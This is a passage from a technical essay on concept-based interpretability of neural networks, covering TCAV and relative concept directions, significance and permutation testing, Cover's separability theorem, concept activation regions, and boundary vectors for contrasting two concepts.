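The relative sensitivity is the sensitivity to C minus the sensitivity to D. Suppose the logit for a network's "hairbrush" class has the gradient (1, 0.2, 0.5) at some input. The sensitivity is 4.2 for brown hair and 4.5 for black hair, so the relative sensitivity is −0.3. It is negative even though brown hair strongly raises the logit, because black hair raises it slightly more. If the gradient is similar for every image in the class, the TCAV score is 1 for brown hair, 1 for black hair and 0 for brown relative to black.

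A positive relative sensitivity is just as ambiguous. The four gradients below all give 0.3.

| Gradient | Sensitivity to brown | Sensitivity to black | Brown relative to black | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0.2) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.3 | Both raise it, brown more |
| (0, 0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | Brown raises it |
| (0, 0, −0.3) | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | Black lowers it |
| (−1, −0.2, −0.5) | −4.2 | −4.5 | 0.3 | Both lower it, black more |

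To find out which case applies, the analyst also needs each input's two ordinary sensitivities. The ordinary TCAV scores aren't enough, because a TCAV score is the share of inputs with positive sensitivity, and subtracting those shares doesn't give the relative score the way subtracting an input's sensitivities gives its relative sensitivity. In the hairbrush example, both ordinary scores are 1, and the relative score could be anything from 0 to 1.

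Rescaling the directions can also reverse the comparison. Kim and colleagues define conceptual sensitivity with vectors of length one. Scaling to that length doesn't affect a TCAV score, which depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, but it can change the result when an analyst compares two ordinary sensitivities. Suppose the ordinary directions are (4, 1, 0) for brown and (4, 0, 3) for black, and the gradient is (1, 0.2, 0.1). The sensitivities are 4.2 for brown and 4.3 for black, so the relative sensitivity is −0.1. After the analyst scales both directions to length one, the sensitivities are 1.02 and 0.86, and brown appears to matter more.

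### The 2018 experiments

In 2018, Kim and colleagues tested two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, with concepts that weren't among the networks' classes. Many of these experiments used relative directions. For the class "zebra", they contrasted each of three textures (stripes, dots and zigzags) with the others. Of the textures whose directions passed a significance test, stripes were consistently the most important. Dots also had a high score in one middle layer of GoogLeNet, but their direction failed the test there.

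This result shows that stripes favour "zebra" more than the other textures do, but dots and zigzags may also favour it. Suppose an image's ordinary sensitivities are 5 for stripes, 4 for dots and 3 for zigzags. Subtracting the average of the other two from each gives relative sensitivities of 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The one for zigzags is negative even though zigzags raise the logit. When the directions are differences of means and the sets are of equal size, the three relative sensitivities always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. With the classifiers that Kim and colleagues trained, the sum doesn't have to be exactly zero, but the scores are still comparisons between textures.

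Some of the other results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines and of Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others suggested bias: the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball", especially in layers closer to the output. But if the comparison set for "female" shows men, a high score could also mean that male features lower the logit for "apron".

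Kim and colleagues also tested a medical model that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). At grade 4, the signs doctors look for had high scores, and a sign that isn't diagnostic had a low one. At grade 1, a type of aneurysm had a fairly high score although it indicates a more severe grade. This fits the model's tendency to mistake grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted wanted the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1. A relative score is useful here because the doctor also wants to compare signs, to see which ones the model relies on most at each grade.

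Kim and colleagues also built a test with a known right answer, which the earlier tests lacked. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. The captions were always correct for one network, and the others had different shares of random words. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each relied on the caption. All four relied more on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers the balance varied between networks. The TCAV scores followed this pattern closely. When 50 people judged from saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, they identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The caption test is better evidence for TCAV than the zebra result, though it covers only a few classes and small differences in training.

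### Small steps and signs

A gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small step, but a real change in a concept moves the activation some distance. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) measure the effect of a finite step instead. They add α v/|v| to the activation, usually with α = 10, and record how much the probability of the class changes. They compare each concept with the other concepts, so the opposite of high image contrast, for example, is low contrast.

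They tested this on microscope images of lymph nodes, after increasing the contrast of all the cancerous tissue in the training data so that the network would learn to use contrast. They then changed each image's contrast by 3% to measure how sensitive the network was to contrast in that image. At an early layer, the finite step identified the more sensitive of two images 92% of the time, while the gradient did so 45% of the time, which is no better than guessing. At three later layers, the finite step was right 83–91% of the time and the gradient 68–70%. The gradient is therefore less accurate than the finite step but still informative at the later layers, and it does worst where many nonlinear layers follow.

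The sign has a different problem in the last hidden layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The gradient is therefore the same for every input, and Pfau and colleagues point out that the sign is too. The TCAV score is then exactly 0 or 1 for almost any vector, even a random one, so a score of 1 in that layer isn't evidence of a strong effect.

The sign of a sensitivity is also unreliable when the sensitivity is close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau note that an analyst might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They show that the variance of the sensitivity falls as the number of random examples grows, but the variance of the TCAV score may not, because when an input's true sensitivity is zero, even a tiny error can change the sign of the estimate. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues propose counting such inputs as about half a vote.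 They divide each sensitivity S by τ, its standard deviation due to sampling, and replace the vote of 0 or 1 with Φ(S/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under their assumptions, this is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

This is helpful for relative directions, which subtract two sensitivities that are often similar. For a difference of means, τ is also easy to compute. With the gradient g fixed, the relative sensitivity is the average of g · a over the examples of C minus its average over the examples of D. Its standard deviation is therefore

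τ = √(Var_C(g · a)/n_C + Var_D(g · a)/n_D),

which is the usual standard error for a difference between two averages. Suppose the hairbrush example used 50 photographs of each hair colour, and g · a has a standard deviation of 1.5 within each set. Then τ is 0.3, and the relative sensitivity of −0.3 is only one standard error below zero. It counts as a vote of 0.16 instead of 0. With a very large set of random images, the ordinary sensitivity to brown hair, 4.2, would be about 20 standard errors above zero. The same photographs can thus establish clearly that brown hair matters and leave it uncertain whether it matters more than black hair. Testing more hairbrush images doesn't resolve this, because they all use the same estimated direction.

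### Why the original significance test doesn't carry over

To rule out chance results, Kim and colleagues retrain each CAV with the same concept images and new batches of random ones. If R runs give TCAV scores with mean m and standard deviation s, their two-sided t-test of whether the mean differs from 0.5 uses

t = (m − 0.5)/(s/√R).

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a slightly different version in current use, which compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on one random set against another. It uses Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. The average random score is often very close to 0.5, so the two versions usually have almost the same reference point.

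Both versions depend on new random images for each run. A relative direction is computed from two fixed sets of photographs, so recomputing the difference of means gives the same vector and the same score. The standard deviation is then zero, and t is undefined. A classifier with a random training procedure gives slightly different vectors, but their spread reflects the training procedure, not the choice of photographs. The analyst can then make almost any result significant by adding runs, without adding photographs of either concept. For example, with a mean score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, t is 0.6 after 10 runs and 4.5 after 500.

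The original test has a milder form of this weakness, since all its runs share the same concept images. Pfau and colleagues checked it on pairs that seemed unrelated, such as textures for the class "great white shark" and colours for "apron", and the t-test found a significant effect in every case. Some of these effects may be real, since the network may use texture to recognise sharks, but a test that finds an effect for every pair is of little use for telling relevant concepts from irrelevant ones.

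### Resampling and shuffling

One alternative is to resample within both sets. From 50 photographs of brown hair, the analyst draws 50 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and does the same for black hair. Repeating this 1,000 times gives 1,000 directions and 1,000 scores, and the range of the middle 95% of scores shows how much the result depends on the particular photographs. The analyst should use this range directly rather than run a t-test on the 1,000 scores, because more resampling alone could again make the test significant.

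Splitting each set into separate batches is less efficient. If 50 photographs are split into five batches of ten, each batch gives a much noisier direction than the full set would. Schnoor and colleagues recommend estimating a single vector and its covariance from all the examples instead of splitting them. Their analysis applies to relative directions without modification because it treats both sets as random samples, whereas Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept set fixed.

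The other replacement is a permutation test, which Pfau and colleagues use. The analyst pools the examples of C and D, shuffles the labels and computes a direction from the shuffled labels. After many repetitions (they used 500), the p-value is the share of shuffled directions whose score is at least as far from neutral as the real direction's score. If the examples come in matched pairs, the shuffle should swap labels within pairs to preserve the matching. Another library, PyTorch Concepts, describes a similar significance test in its documentation for *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, a comparison with CAVs fitted on random labels. The function doesn't run this test, so users have to run it themselves.

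Shuffling tests whether the division into brown and black matters to the class, while resampling shows how far the estimate would vary with other photographs from the same sources. Neither shows whether the effect comes from hair colour or from another difference between the sets, such as lighting.

For textures and sharks, Pfau and colleagues' full method found a significant effect in 13% of cases, and in none after they corrected for the number of tests. The permutation test only partly explains the low rate. When combined with the original gradient-based score, it still found an effect in 60% of cases. Their finite-step score with a t-test found an effect in 93%. With three textures and five layers, each percentage probably represents 15 tests, so the exact values don't mean much.

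A permutation test also fails in the last hidden layer if it uses the TCAV score, which is the share of inputs with positive sensitivity. The real direction and every shuffled one score either 0 or 1, which are equally far from 0.5, so the p-value is always 1. Using the average sensitivity instead avoids this.

### What Captum computes

Captum, an open-source library for interpreting PyTorch models, accepts any list of concepts, so an analyst can contrast stripes with dots or with random images. For each concept, it returns the TCAV score and a "magnitude". The code computes the magnitude as the average sensitivity, which can be any number and depends on the length of the classifier's weight vector. The documentation instead defines it as the positive sensitivities' share of the total, which lies between 0 and 1.

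With two concepts, the classifier learns a single weight vector, and Captum assigns that vector to one concept and its negative to the other, so one result determines the other. In one comparison of stripes with random images, the TCAV scores for "zebra" are 0.98 for stripes and 0.02 for the random images, and the magnitudes are 1.9685 and −1.9685. The 0.02 is not a separate finding about the random images, just as a low score for black hair would not be separate from a high score for brown.

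The library's TCAV class doesn't include a significance test. Captum's tutorial for images, *Show cases Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset*, adds one in its own code. It compares stripes with four random sets and runs a two-sample t-test between the four scores for stripes and the four scores for the random sets. The test assumes that these are independent samples, but each random score is simply one minus the stripes score from the same comparison. If the scores for stripes have mean m and standard deviation s over R comparisons, the result is

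t = (2m − 1)/(s√(2/R)) = √2 × (m − 0.5)/(s/√R).

This is √2 times the value from the ordinary test against 0.5, and the test counts eight observations instead of four. Even if the four scores were independent and normally distributed around 0.5, the test would find a significant difference about 18% of the time instead of 5%. The result for stripes probably still holds, since the printed scores are all 0.98 or 1, but the test could wrongly find a weaker concept significant. Captum's text tutorial uses the same test for positive adjectives against five neutral sets. It scores three sentences at a time, so each TCAV score can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1.

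The image tutorial also compares stripes, zigzags and dots with each other, a relative comparison like the one from 2018. It runs this comparison once, without a test, and concludes from the high score that stripes are "an essential concept" for predicting zebras. The score supports only the weaker claim that stripes favour "zebra" more than the other two textures do.

To test such a comparison in Captum, an analyst has to define each resampled or shuffled set as a new concept, with its own name and number. Running the scoring function again on the same concepts only reloads their saved vectors. Forcing the library to retrain produces some variation, because the default classifier sets aside a random third of the examples each time. But the training sets overlap heavily, so this variation is too small. For a difference of means, the variance would be only about a third of what new photographs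 would cause.

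## What has to be separable?

A relative direction v(C,D) represents a real contrast only if the activations of C and D differ in a way that also holds for new examples. Finding a hyperplane that separates the collected examples isn't enough, because in a large layer one almost always exists, even if the labels are random. Some methods also give a direction when no hyperplane separates the examples.

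### Two assumptions

Walker states two assumptions behind concept vectors. The first is linear separability, meaning that some hyperplane separates all the activations of one concept from all those of the other. The second is homogeneity, meaning that the activations of a concept are uniform enough for a single vector to capture most of its meaning.

Sets can be separable without being homogeneous. A collection of photographs labelled "crane" might contain both birds and building machinery. A hyperplane may separate all their activations from those of boat photographs, but the average crane activation lies between two clusters, perhaps where there are no activations. The direction from boats to that average describes neither birds nor machines well. Walker gives three possible reasons for an irregular set of activations: the network has not identified the concept as significant by that layer,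 the task requires it to distinguish a sub-concept, or it uses the concept non-linearly.

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, measured something close to homogeneity in two image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They averaged the activations of 100 images to get a typical pattern for each concept, then measured how much the activations for single images differed from it. Images of cats, dogs and cars, which the networks had learned to classify, stayed close to their patterns. Microscope images and photographs of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, are not ImageNet classes, and they differed much more from theirs. Part of the difference may be because these images are more varied than photographs of cats.

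The same test showed differences within a concept. Turkish streets fitted the pattern for Indian streets less well than other Indian streets did, but standing cats fitted the pattern for sleeping cats about as well as sleeping cats did. An analyst who collects streets from one country may therefore get a direction that partly represents the country. It's hard to guess in advance which variations matter.

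### Is a second concept easier to separate than everything else?

Walker uses only relative vectors, because he expects linear separability to hold more often between two distinct, well-defined concepts than between a concept and its absence. Geometry supports this, since a hyperplane that separates brown hair from everything else also separates it from black hair, but one that separates brown from black may not separate brown from everything else. Suppose a layer represents hair colour only by its lightness, with black at 1, brown at 2 and blond at 3. A threshold of 1.5 separates brown from black and a threshold of 2.5 separates brown from blond, but no single threshold separates brown from both.

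A set of random images may also contain the concept. If 10 of 50 random photographs show brown hair, even a classifier that recognises brown hair perfectly will get those 10 wrong, so its accuracy on 50 concept images and 50 random ones is 90%. Using photographs of black hair as the comparison set avoids this.

In practice, however, analysts compare a concept with a small random sample of everything else, which consists mostly of easy cases such as teapots and landscapes and may contain no close concept. Two close concepts can be much harder to separate than a concept and random data. In the hair example with three coordinates, typical brown hair is at (4, 1, 0), typical black hair at (4, 0, 1) and the average random photograph at (0, 0, 0). If each coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 within each set, the best hyperplane classifies 98% of photographs correctly for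 brown hair against random, but only 76% for brown against black.

An input that shows both concepts, like the earlier portrait of two people with different hair colours, belongs in both sets, but no boundary can put its activation on both sides. The analyst has to crop such photographs or leave them out.

Walker's digits avoid these difficulties because each image shows exactly one digit. He also kept only the images that the network classified correctly, which nearly guarantees that the classes are separable. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, explain why this works in the last hidden layer. Because the logits there depend linearly on the activations, the points at which two logits are equal form a hyperplane. Every correctly classified 7 has a higher logit for 7 than for 0, and every correctly classified 0 has the reverse, so this hyperplane separates them.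 Correct classification guarantees this only for pairs of classes, and a single hyperplane may not separate the 7s from all the other digits. Brown and black hair are usually not classes of the network, so an analyst has to check whether they are separable.

Ponde and colleagues also compared pairs of topics in two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT. Using 100 sentences per topic, they divided the average cosine distance between sentences on different topics by the average distance within a topic, so a ratio of 1 means no separation.

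| Pair | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hate speech and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

They conclude that separation weakens as the distinction becomes more ambiguous. But the evidence for close topics is mixed, because BERT's ratio is slightly higher for the two branches of computer science than for computer science and Shakespeare. Separation drops clearly only for hate speech, a category on which human annotators often disagree. The tweets in that comparison also all come from one collection about the 2020 US election, so they probably differ less in style and subject than the other pairs.

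A hyperplane can separate two sets well even when the ratio of between-set to within-set distances is close to 1. For example, two sets of activations might have 1,000 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and averages that differ by 6 in one coordinate and not at all in the others. The typical Euclidean distance between examples from different sets is only 0.9% greater than between examples from the same set, because the other 999 coordinates contribute most of the distance. A threshold on the one coordinate that differs still classifies 99.9% of the examples correctly.

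### Why separating the training data proves little

*Probing the Probes* reported perfect accuracy on training examples, but in a large layer this would occur for almost any two sets of images. This follows from Thomas Cover's theorem on the number of ways a hyperplane can divide a set of points, which he set out in a technical report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), and published in a journal the following year.

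A labelling assigns each of p points to C or to D, so there are 2^p labellings. The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which rules out coincidental alignments. In a plane, this means no three points on one line; in d dimensions, no more than d points on one hyperplane. The number of labellings that some hyperplane can separate is then

H(p, d) = 2 Σ_{i=0}^{d} (p−1 choose i),

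where (n choose i) is the number of ways to pick i things out of n, and is zero if i is larger than n. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves a version for hyperplanes through the origin. Allowing an offset is equivalent to adding one dimension, which gives the formula above.

For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. Orhan's proof adds one point at a time. A line can separate all eight labellings of the first three points. For six of these, the separating line can pass through the fourth point, and shifting the line slightly puts that point on either side, so each of the six extends to two labellings of four points. The remaining two extend to only one each, for a total of 14. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no line can separate give one label to one pair of diagonally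 opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

Crabbé and van der Schaar use this arrangement to show that separable classes don't guarantee separable concepts. Their example is a network that classifies tigers, zebras, lions and cows, with each class forming a cluster. If tigers and zebras lie at opposite corners of a square, and lions and cows at the other two, a line can separate any two classes, but no line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. This failure requires the clusters to lie close to one plane. In three dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16, which is the number of ways to label four clusters, so a plane can separate every labelling if the clusters are tight and sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. The example proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is common in layers with hundreds of dimensions.

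Image classifiers are usually at the other extreme. Suppose an analyst has 70 photographs of each concept and uses a layer with 100,352 dimensions (a flattened 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 values at each position). The sum in the formula then includes every term up to (139 choose 139) and comes to 2^139, so H is 2^140, the total number of labellings. If the activations are in general position, a hyperplane can separate the photographs of brown hair from those of black hair, but one can also separate any other two groups of the photographs, even groups chosen by tossing a coin. Finding such a hyperplane amounts to solving 140 linear equations with 100,353 unknowns.

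The study by Ponde and colleagues also has fewer sentences than dimensions. Each pair of topics has 200 sentences, while the layers have 2,880 dimensions in GPT-OSS-20B and 1,024 in BERT. A hyperplane should be able to separate even the hate speech from the other tweets in that sample, but this would not be evidence that it could classify new tweets.

Separation is much better evidence in a small layer. Cover found that a linear classifier has a natural capacity of two points per adjustable weight, the number at which half of all labellings are separable. Walker's 64-dimensional layer gives a classifier 64 weights and an adjustable threshold, so its capacity is 130 points. About 99.9% of the labellings of 100 points are separable, but fewer than one in a million of the labellings of 200 points are. If a hyperplane in that layer separates thousands of 7s from thousands of 0s, chance is not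 a plausible explanation.

Cover calls a new point ambiguous if the training points don't determine its class, meaning that one separating hyperplane puts it with C and another puts it with D. When there are fewer training points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. In the layer with 100,352 dimensions, the colour assigned to a new photograph therefore depends on which hyperplane the training method chooses to separate the 140 photographs, for example the one with the widest margin. In the 64-dimensional layer, about 11% of new points are ambiguous even with 650 training points, if the labels are random.

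As Cover points out, his calculation ignores bunching, the tendency of points in the same category to lie near each other. It also ignores that training tends to place the boundary midway between the categories. An analyst hopes to find bunching in a network's activations, and to test for it has to train the classifier on some of the examples and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the labels are shuffled, the classifier can still reach 100% accuracy on the training examples, but its accuracy on the held-out examples should stay near 50%.

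A single small held-out set gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the analyst holds out 28 of the 140 photographs and the classifier gets 21 right, its accuracy is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 89%. Repeating the split so that each photograph is held out once makes better use of the data. Near-duplicates, such as frames from one video, should stay on the same side of the split, as should the two members of a matched pair. Otherwise the test examples are not really new.

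### Which methods need separable sets?

A CAV can be found even when the two sets of examples overlap. Analysts normally use a soft-margin support vector machine, which penalises errors instead of forbidding them. Logistic regression and Fisher's discriminant don't need separable sets either. Crabbé and van der Schaar write that a CAV requires a separating hyperplane, which is true of a hard-margin support vector machine because it permits no errors and so has no solution if the sets overlap.

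The difference of means requires only that the two averages differ. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, computes it at every layer of 35 language models, including early layers in which the two sets overlap heavily. It is also robust to a comparison set that contains some of the concept. If a fifth of the random photographs show brown hair, and their average activation is the same as that of the concept set, then

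μ_C − (0.8 μ_Q + 0.2 μ_C) = 0.8 (μ_C − μ_Q),

where μ_Q is the average of the other random photographs. The vector is a fifth shorter but has the same direction.

A difference of means, like a CAV, can be computed from two random sets of photographs, and the calculation doesn't show that the result is only noise. The analyst can again use a held-out test, projecting new examples of C and D onto the vector and checking whether a threshold halfway between the two averages sorts them correctly.

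### Separable pairs without a shared direction

Linear classifiers can separate every pair of concepts accurately even if the pairs don't share a direction. Suppose a language model represents the twelve months as points on a circle, 30 degrees apart, with January at (1, 0), February at (0.87, 0.5), July at (−1, 0) and August at (−0.87, −0.5). If the activations for each month form a tight cluster, a line can separate any two months, or any one month from the other eleven.

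The step from January to February is (−0.13, 0.5), and the step from July to August is exactly the opposite, (0.13, −0.5). Both are valid relative directions, but no single direction represents "one month later". Averaging all twelve steps gives zero because they form a closed loop. A step taken from one month can even have the reverse meaning at another. Adding the January step to July gives (−1.13, 0.5), and the nearest month to that point is June, at (−0.87, 0.5).

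Other contrasts between months do have a direction. The vector from July to January is (2, 0), and projecting onto it ranks the months from northern-hemisphere midsummer to midwinter. February and December get the same score, as do April and October, because the projection discards each month's second coordinate.

Cover's formula also shows that a line can produce only 134 of the 4,096 ways to divide twelve points in a plane into two groups. When the months lie in order around a circle, a line can cut off only an unbroken run of them, so it can separate October to March from April to September, but not the months with 31 days from the others. If a linear classifier separates the 31-day months on held-out data, it must be using activations outside the plane of the circle.

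Real language models contain such structures, like the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. Engels and colleagues, whose work Henry cites, could not break down circular representations of temporal concepts into independent one-dimensional features. An analyst can test for this by comparing the difference vectors for several pairs. One vector can summarise them if they point in similar directions, but averaging them loses the structure if their cosine similarities range from 1 to −1, as on the circle.

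### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar represent a concept by a region of activation space, which can have a curved boundary and several separate parts, so the concept doesn't have to be separable by a hyperplane. They assume that if two activations are close together in a densely populated part of the space, the concept is either present in both or absent from both. They call this assumption concept smoothness.

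The method measures closeness with a kernel, a function κ(a, b) that is larger the closer a and b are. One common choice is exp(−|a − b|²/2). With n examples on each side, c_i for the concept and d_j for the comparison set, the concept density at a point a is

ρ(a) = (1/n) Σ_i κ(a, c_i) − (1/n) Σ_j κ(a, d_j).

The concept density is positive where the concept's examples are denser and negative where the comparison examples are denser. In the example with four animals, let tigers be at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). The striped and plain animals both average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. The concept density is 0.37 at the tigers and zebras and −0.37 at the lions and cows, so its sign separates the striped animals from the plain ones.

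Summing over all the examples for every new point is slow when the sets are large. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore use the same kind of kernel to train a support vector machine, which uses only some of the examples to classify each point. The concept activation region is the part of the space that the support vector machine assigns to the concept.

In their experiments, the comparison sets show the absence of a concept, but an analyst can use examples of a second concept instead. The two sums in the density can then distinguish inputs that a relative direction can't. The teapot at (0, 0, 0) and the portrait at (4, 1, 1) both score zero on the relative direction, and both have a concept density of zero. But with one typical photograph of each colour as the examples, both sums are 0.61 for the portrait and 0.0002 for the teapot.

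Crabbé and van der Schaar compared regions with linear classifiers on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species. The concepts were attributes such as loops in digits or the colour of a bird's wings. For each concept, they trained on 200 positive and 200 negative examples and tested on 100 new ones. Regions were substantially more accurate, particularly in the deeper layers. They attribute this to the deeper layers having fewer dimensions, citing Cover's theorem, but the theorem concerns only the training points. It seems at least as likely that the deeper layers group images by class, which scatters a concept like "loop" over the separate clusters for 0, 6, 8 and 9.

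A linear boundary is sometimes enough. Crabbé and van der Schaar also trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and looked for the five grades that doctors use to describe how likely the cancer is to spread. Linear classifiers recognised each grade with 90–100% accuracy on new patients. The grade is neither an input nor an output of the network, although doctors calculate it from two scores that are inputs.

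To relate concepts to classes, the region method replaces the TCAV score with the share of a class's images that fall inside the concept's region. Its correlation with the true share of images showing the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. The comparison favours regions because a TCAV score measures how the logit responds to a concept, not how often the concept occurs. A network could detect yellow wings in every photograph of a species without using them to classify the species.

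The main drawback of a region is that it has no single direction. The density has a gradient at each point, but in the animal example, the direction from a plain animal to a striped one depends on the starting point. An analyst therefore can't get one vector to add to every activation from a region of this kind.

### Separation across layers and tokens

How separable concepts are depends on the layer. Walker trained classifiers at each layer of a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers' training losses fell from layer to layer, and by layer 6 a classifier could distinguish the classes fairly accurately.

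Henry followed seven contrasts, including sentiment, negation and certainty, through the layers of 35 language models. The measure of separation is the distance between the two averages, divided by the typical spread within the sets:

|μ_C − μ_D| / √(½ (tr S_C + tr S_D)).

Here tr S is the variance summed over all coordinates. In the model Pythia-1.4B, separation for sentiment peaks at layer 10, 42% of the way through the network, while separation between earlier and later events peaks at both layer 4 and layer 12. On average, Henry counts 2.2 peaks per contrast and model, though this includes even very slight ones. An analyst who takes a direction only from the "best" layer may therefore miss another layer where the contrast is also clear.

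Henry warns that this measure need not rise and fall with linear separability. In the earlier example with 1,000 coordinates, the measure is only 0.19, although a hyperplane classifies 99.9% of the examples correctly. With two coordinates, the same standard deviation, and averages that differ by 0.5, the measure is 0.35, although the best accuracy is 60%. A peak is therefore a reason to try a layer, but held-out accuracy at that layer is still the better test.

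Within a layer, some tokens represent a concept much more clearly than others. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) used images and texts with labels marking each concept's tokens. They projected the tokens' activations onto a concept vector and measured what share of the concept's tokens scored higher than 98% of the tokens from inputs without the concept. On OpenSurfaces, an image dataset, this share grew with depth and levelled off in the middle layers, averaging only about 40% at its highest.

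That figure alone doesn't show how much the two groups overlap. If both had bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a share of 0.4 would correspond to a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, and a threshold midway between them would classify 82% of tokens correctly. Goldberg and colleagues instead found that a minority of tokens score very high and much of the rest overlaps with the background. They attribute this to attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. When a head both reads and writes a concept's direction, tokens with high scores draw most on other tokens with high scores, and the gaps between the highest scores grow fastest at first.

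The high scores also help detect whether an image contains a concept. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, detection using only the highest-scoring tokens had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all tokens and 0.69 for asking the model directly. Including tokens beyond the top 5–10% of the concept's own scores made detection worse.

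These results compare the presence of a concept with its absence, but they suggest a problem for relative directions too. If only 40% of the tokens in each set carry the contrast and the rest are the same on average in both sets, the difference of means is 40% as long as it would be if every token carried it. With the same amount of noise per token, the analyst needs about six times as many tokens to estimate the direction equally well.

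## Does the boundary between two concepts give a better direction?

A concept boundary vector is a relative direction computed only from the activations of C that lie close to D and the activations of D that lie close to C. Walker proposed it in December 2024 and found that it could change an image classifier's answer with smaller perturbations than a CAV needed. The study compares boundary vectors only with CAVs, so whether they improve on the difference of means is unknown.

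### From nearest neighbours to one vector

Walker's complaint about CAVs is that many classifiers can separate the same two sets of activations well and still have different normals, so the vector may depend on the classifier's random starting weights. The proposed remedy rests on the hypothesis that the shape of the boundary between two concepts carries much of the meaning of the contrast. The algorithm has five steps:

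1. For each activation of C, find the nearest activation of D and record the pair.
2. For each activation of D, find the nearest activation of C and record the pair in a second list.
3. Keep a pair from the first list only if its C member also appears in the second list. Keep a pair from the second list only if its D member also appears in the first. Remove duplicates.
4. In each remaining pair, subtract the D member from the C member and scale the difference to length one. The results are the boundary normal vectors.
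5. Find the single vector that is most aligned with them, measured by cosine similarity.

Suppose C has activations at (4, 3), (2, 0) and (6, −6) in a plane, and D has activations at (0, 0), (−1, 6) and (−5, 3). The distances between them are as follows.

| C \ D | (0, 0) | (−1, 6) | (−5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 5.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| (2, 0) | 2.0 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| (6, −6) | 8.5 | 13.9 | 14.2 |

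The smallest number in every row is in the first column, so all three C points pair with (0, 0). The smallest number in each column pairs (0, 0) and (−5, 3) with (2, 0), and (−1, 6) with (4, 3). Step 3 discards (6, −6) because it isn't the nearest C point to any D point, and discards (−5, 3) and (−1, 6) because neither is the nearest D point to any C point. The two remaining pairs have differences (2, 0) and (4, 3), which become (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to unit length.

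The vector with the highest average cosine similarity to a set of unit vectors points along their sum, which here is (1.8, 0.6), 18 degrees above the first axis. The formula is the same as for the average of rescaled differences between matched prompts, so only how the algorithm chooses the pairs is new.

The difference of means for these points is (4, −1) − (−2, 3) = (6, −4), which is 34 degrees below the first axis and 52 degrees from the boundary vector. A support vector machine gives (1, 0), because the two closest points, (2, 0) and (0, 0), determine its margin. A widest-margin CAV therefore also depends on the points near the gap, which weakens Walker's claim that CAVs take less account of the boundary.

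The printed pseudocode has a mistake in step 3, which goes through the first list twice and never uses the second. The condition in the second pass is always true for pairs in the first list. Followed literally, the pseudocode would keep every C point, including (6, −6), and the vector would lie 2 degrees below the axis instead of 18 above it. The number of pairs would also always equal the number of C activations, but Walker reports that it changes from layer to layer, so the experiments presumably used the version described in words, which is the one above.

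### Changing one digit into another

The main experiments use the small digit recogniser mentioned earlier, a convolutional network trained on the MNIST image collection. Walker judges a vector by how strongly it influences the model. Logit influence measures the vector's effect on the logits. A good vector from 7 to 0 should raise the logit for 0 (the target) and lower the logit for 7 (the source). By this standard, Walker concludes that boundary vectors encode the relation between two digits more effectively than CAVs do.

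A related test measures how far an activation must move before the network changes its classification. Walker takes activations of 0 that belong to boundary pairs and pushes them along the vector towards 2 until the network classifies them as 2. An optimiser then looks for noise that produces the same shift in the activation when added to the original image. The altered images were closer to the originals with boundary vectors.

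This advantage could be peculiar to the activations near the boundary, which also determine the vector. Walker raises this objection and tests it by repeating the comparison of distances in activation space on the whole cluster of 0s. The advantage persisted, which is good evidence that the vector isn't merely fitted to a few unusual points.

The two tests are less independent than they look. Let g be the gradient of the target logit minus the source logit, let m be the source's lead, and let θ be the angle between g and the concept vector. If the logits depend linearly on the layer's activations and no third digit intervenes, the distance to reclassification is

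m / (|g| cos θ).

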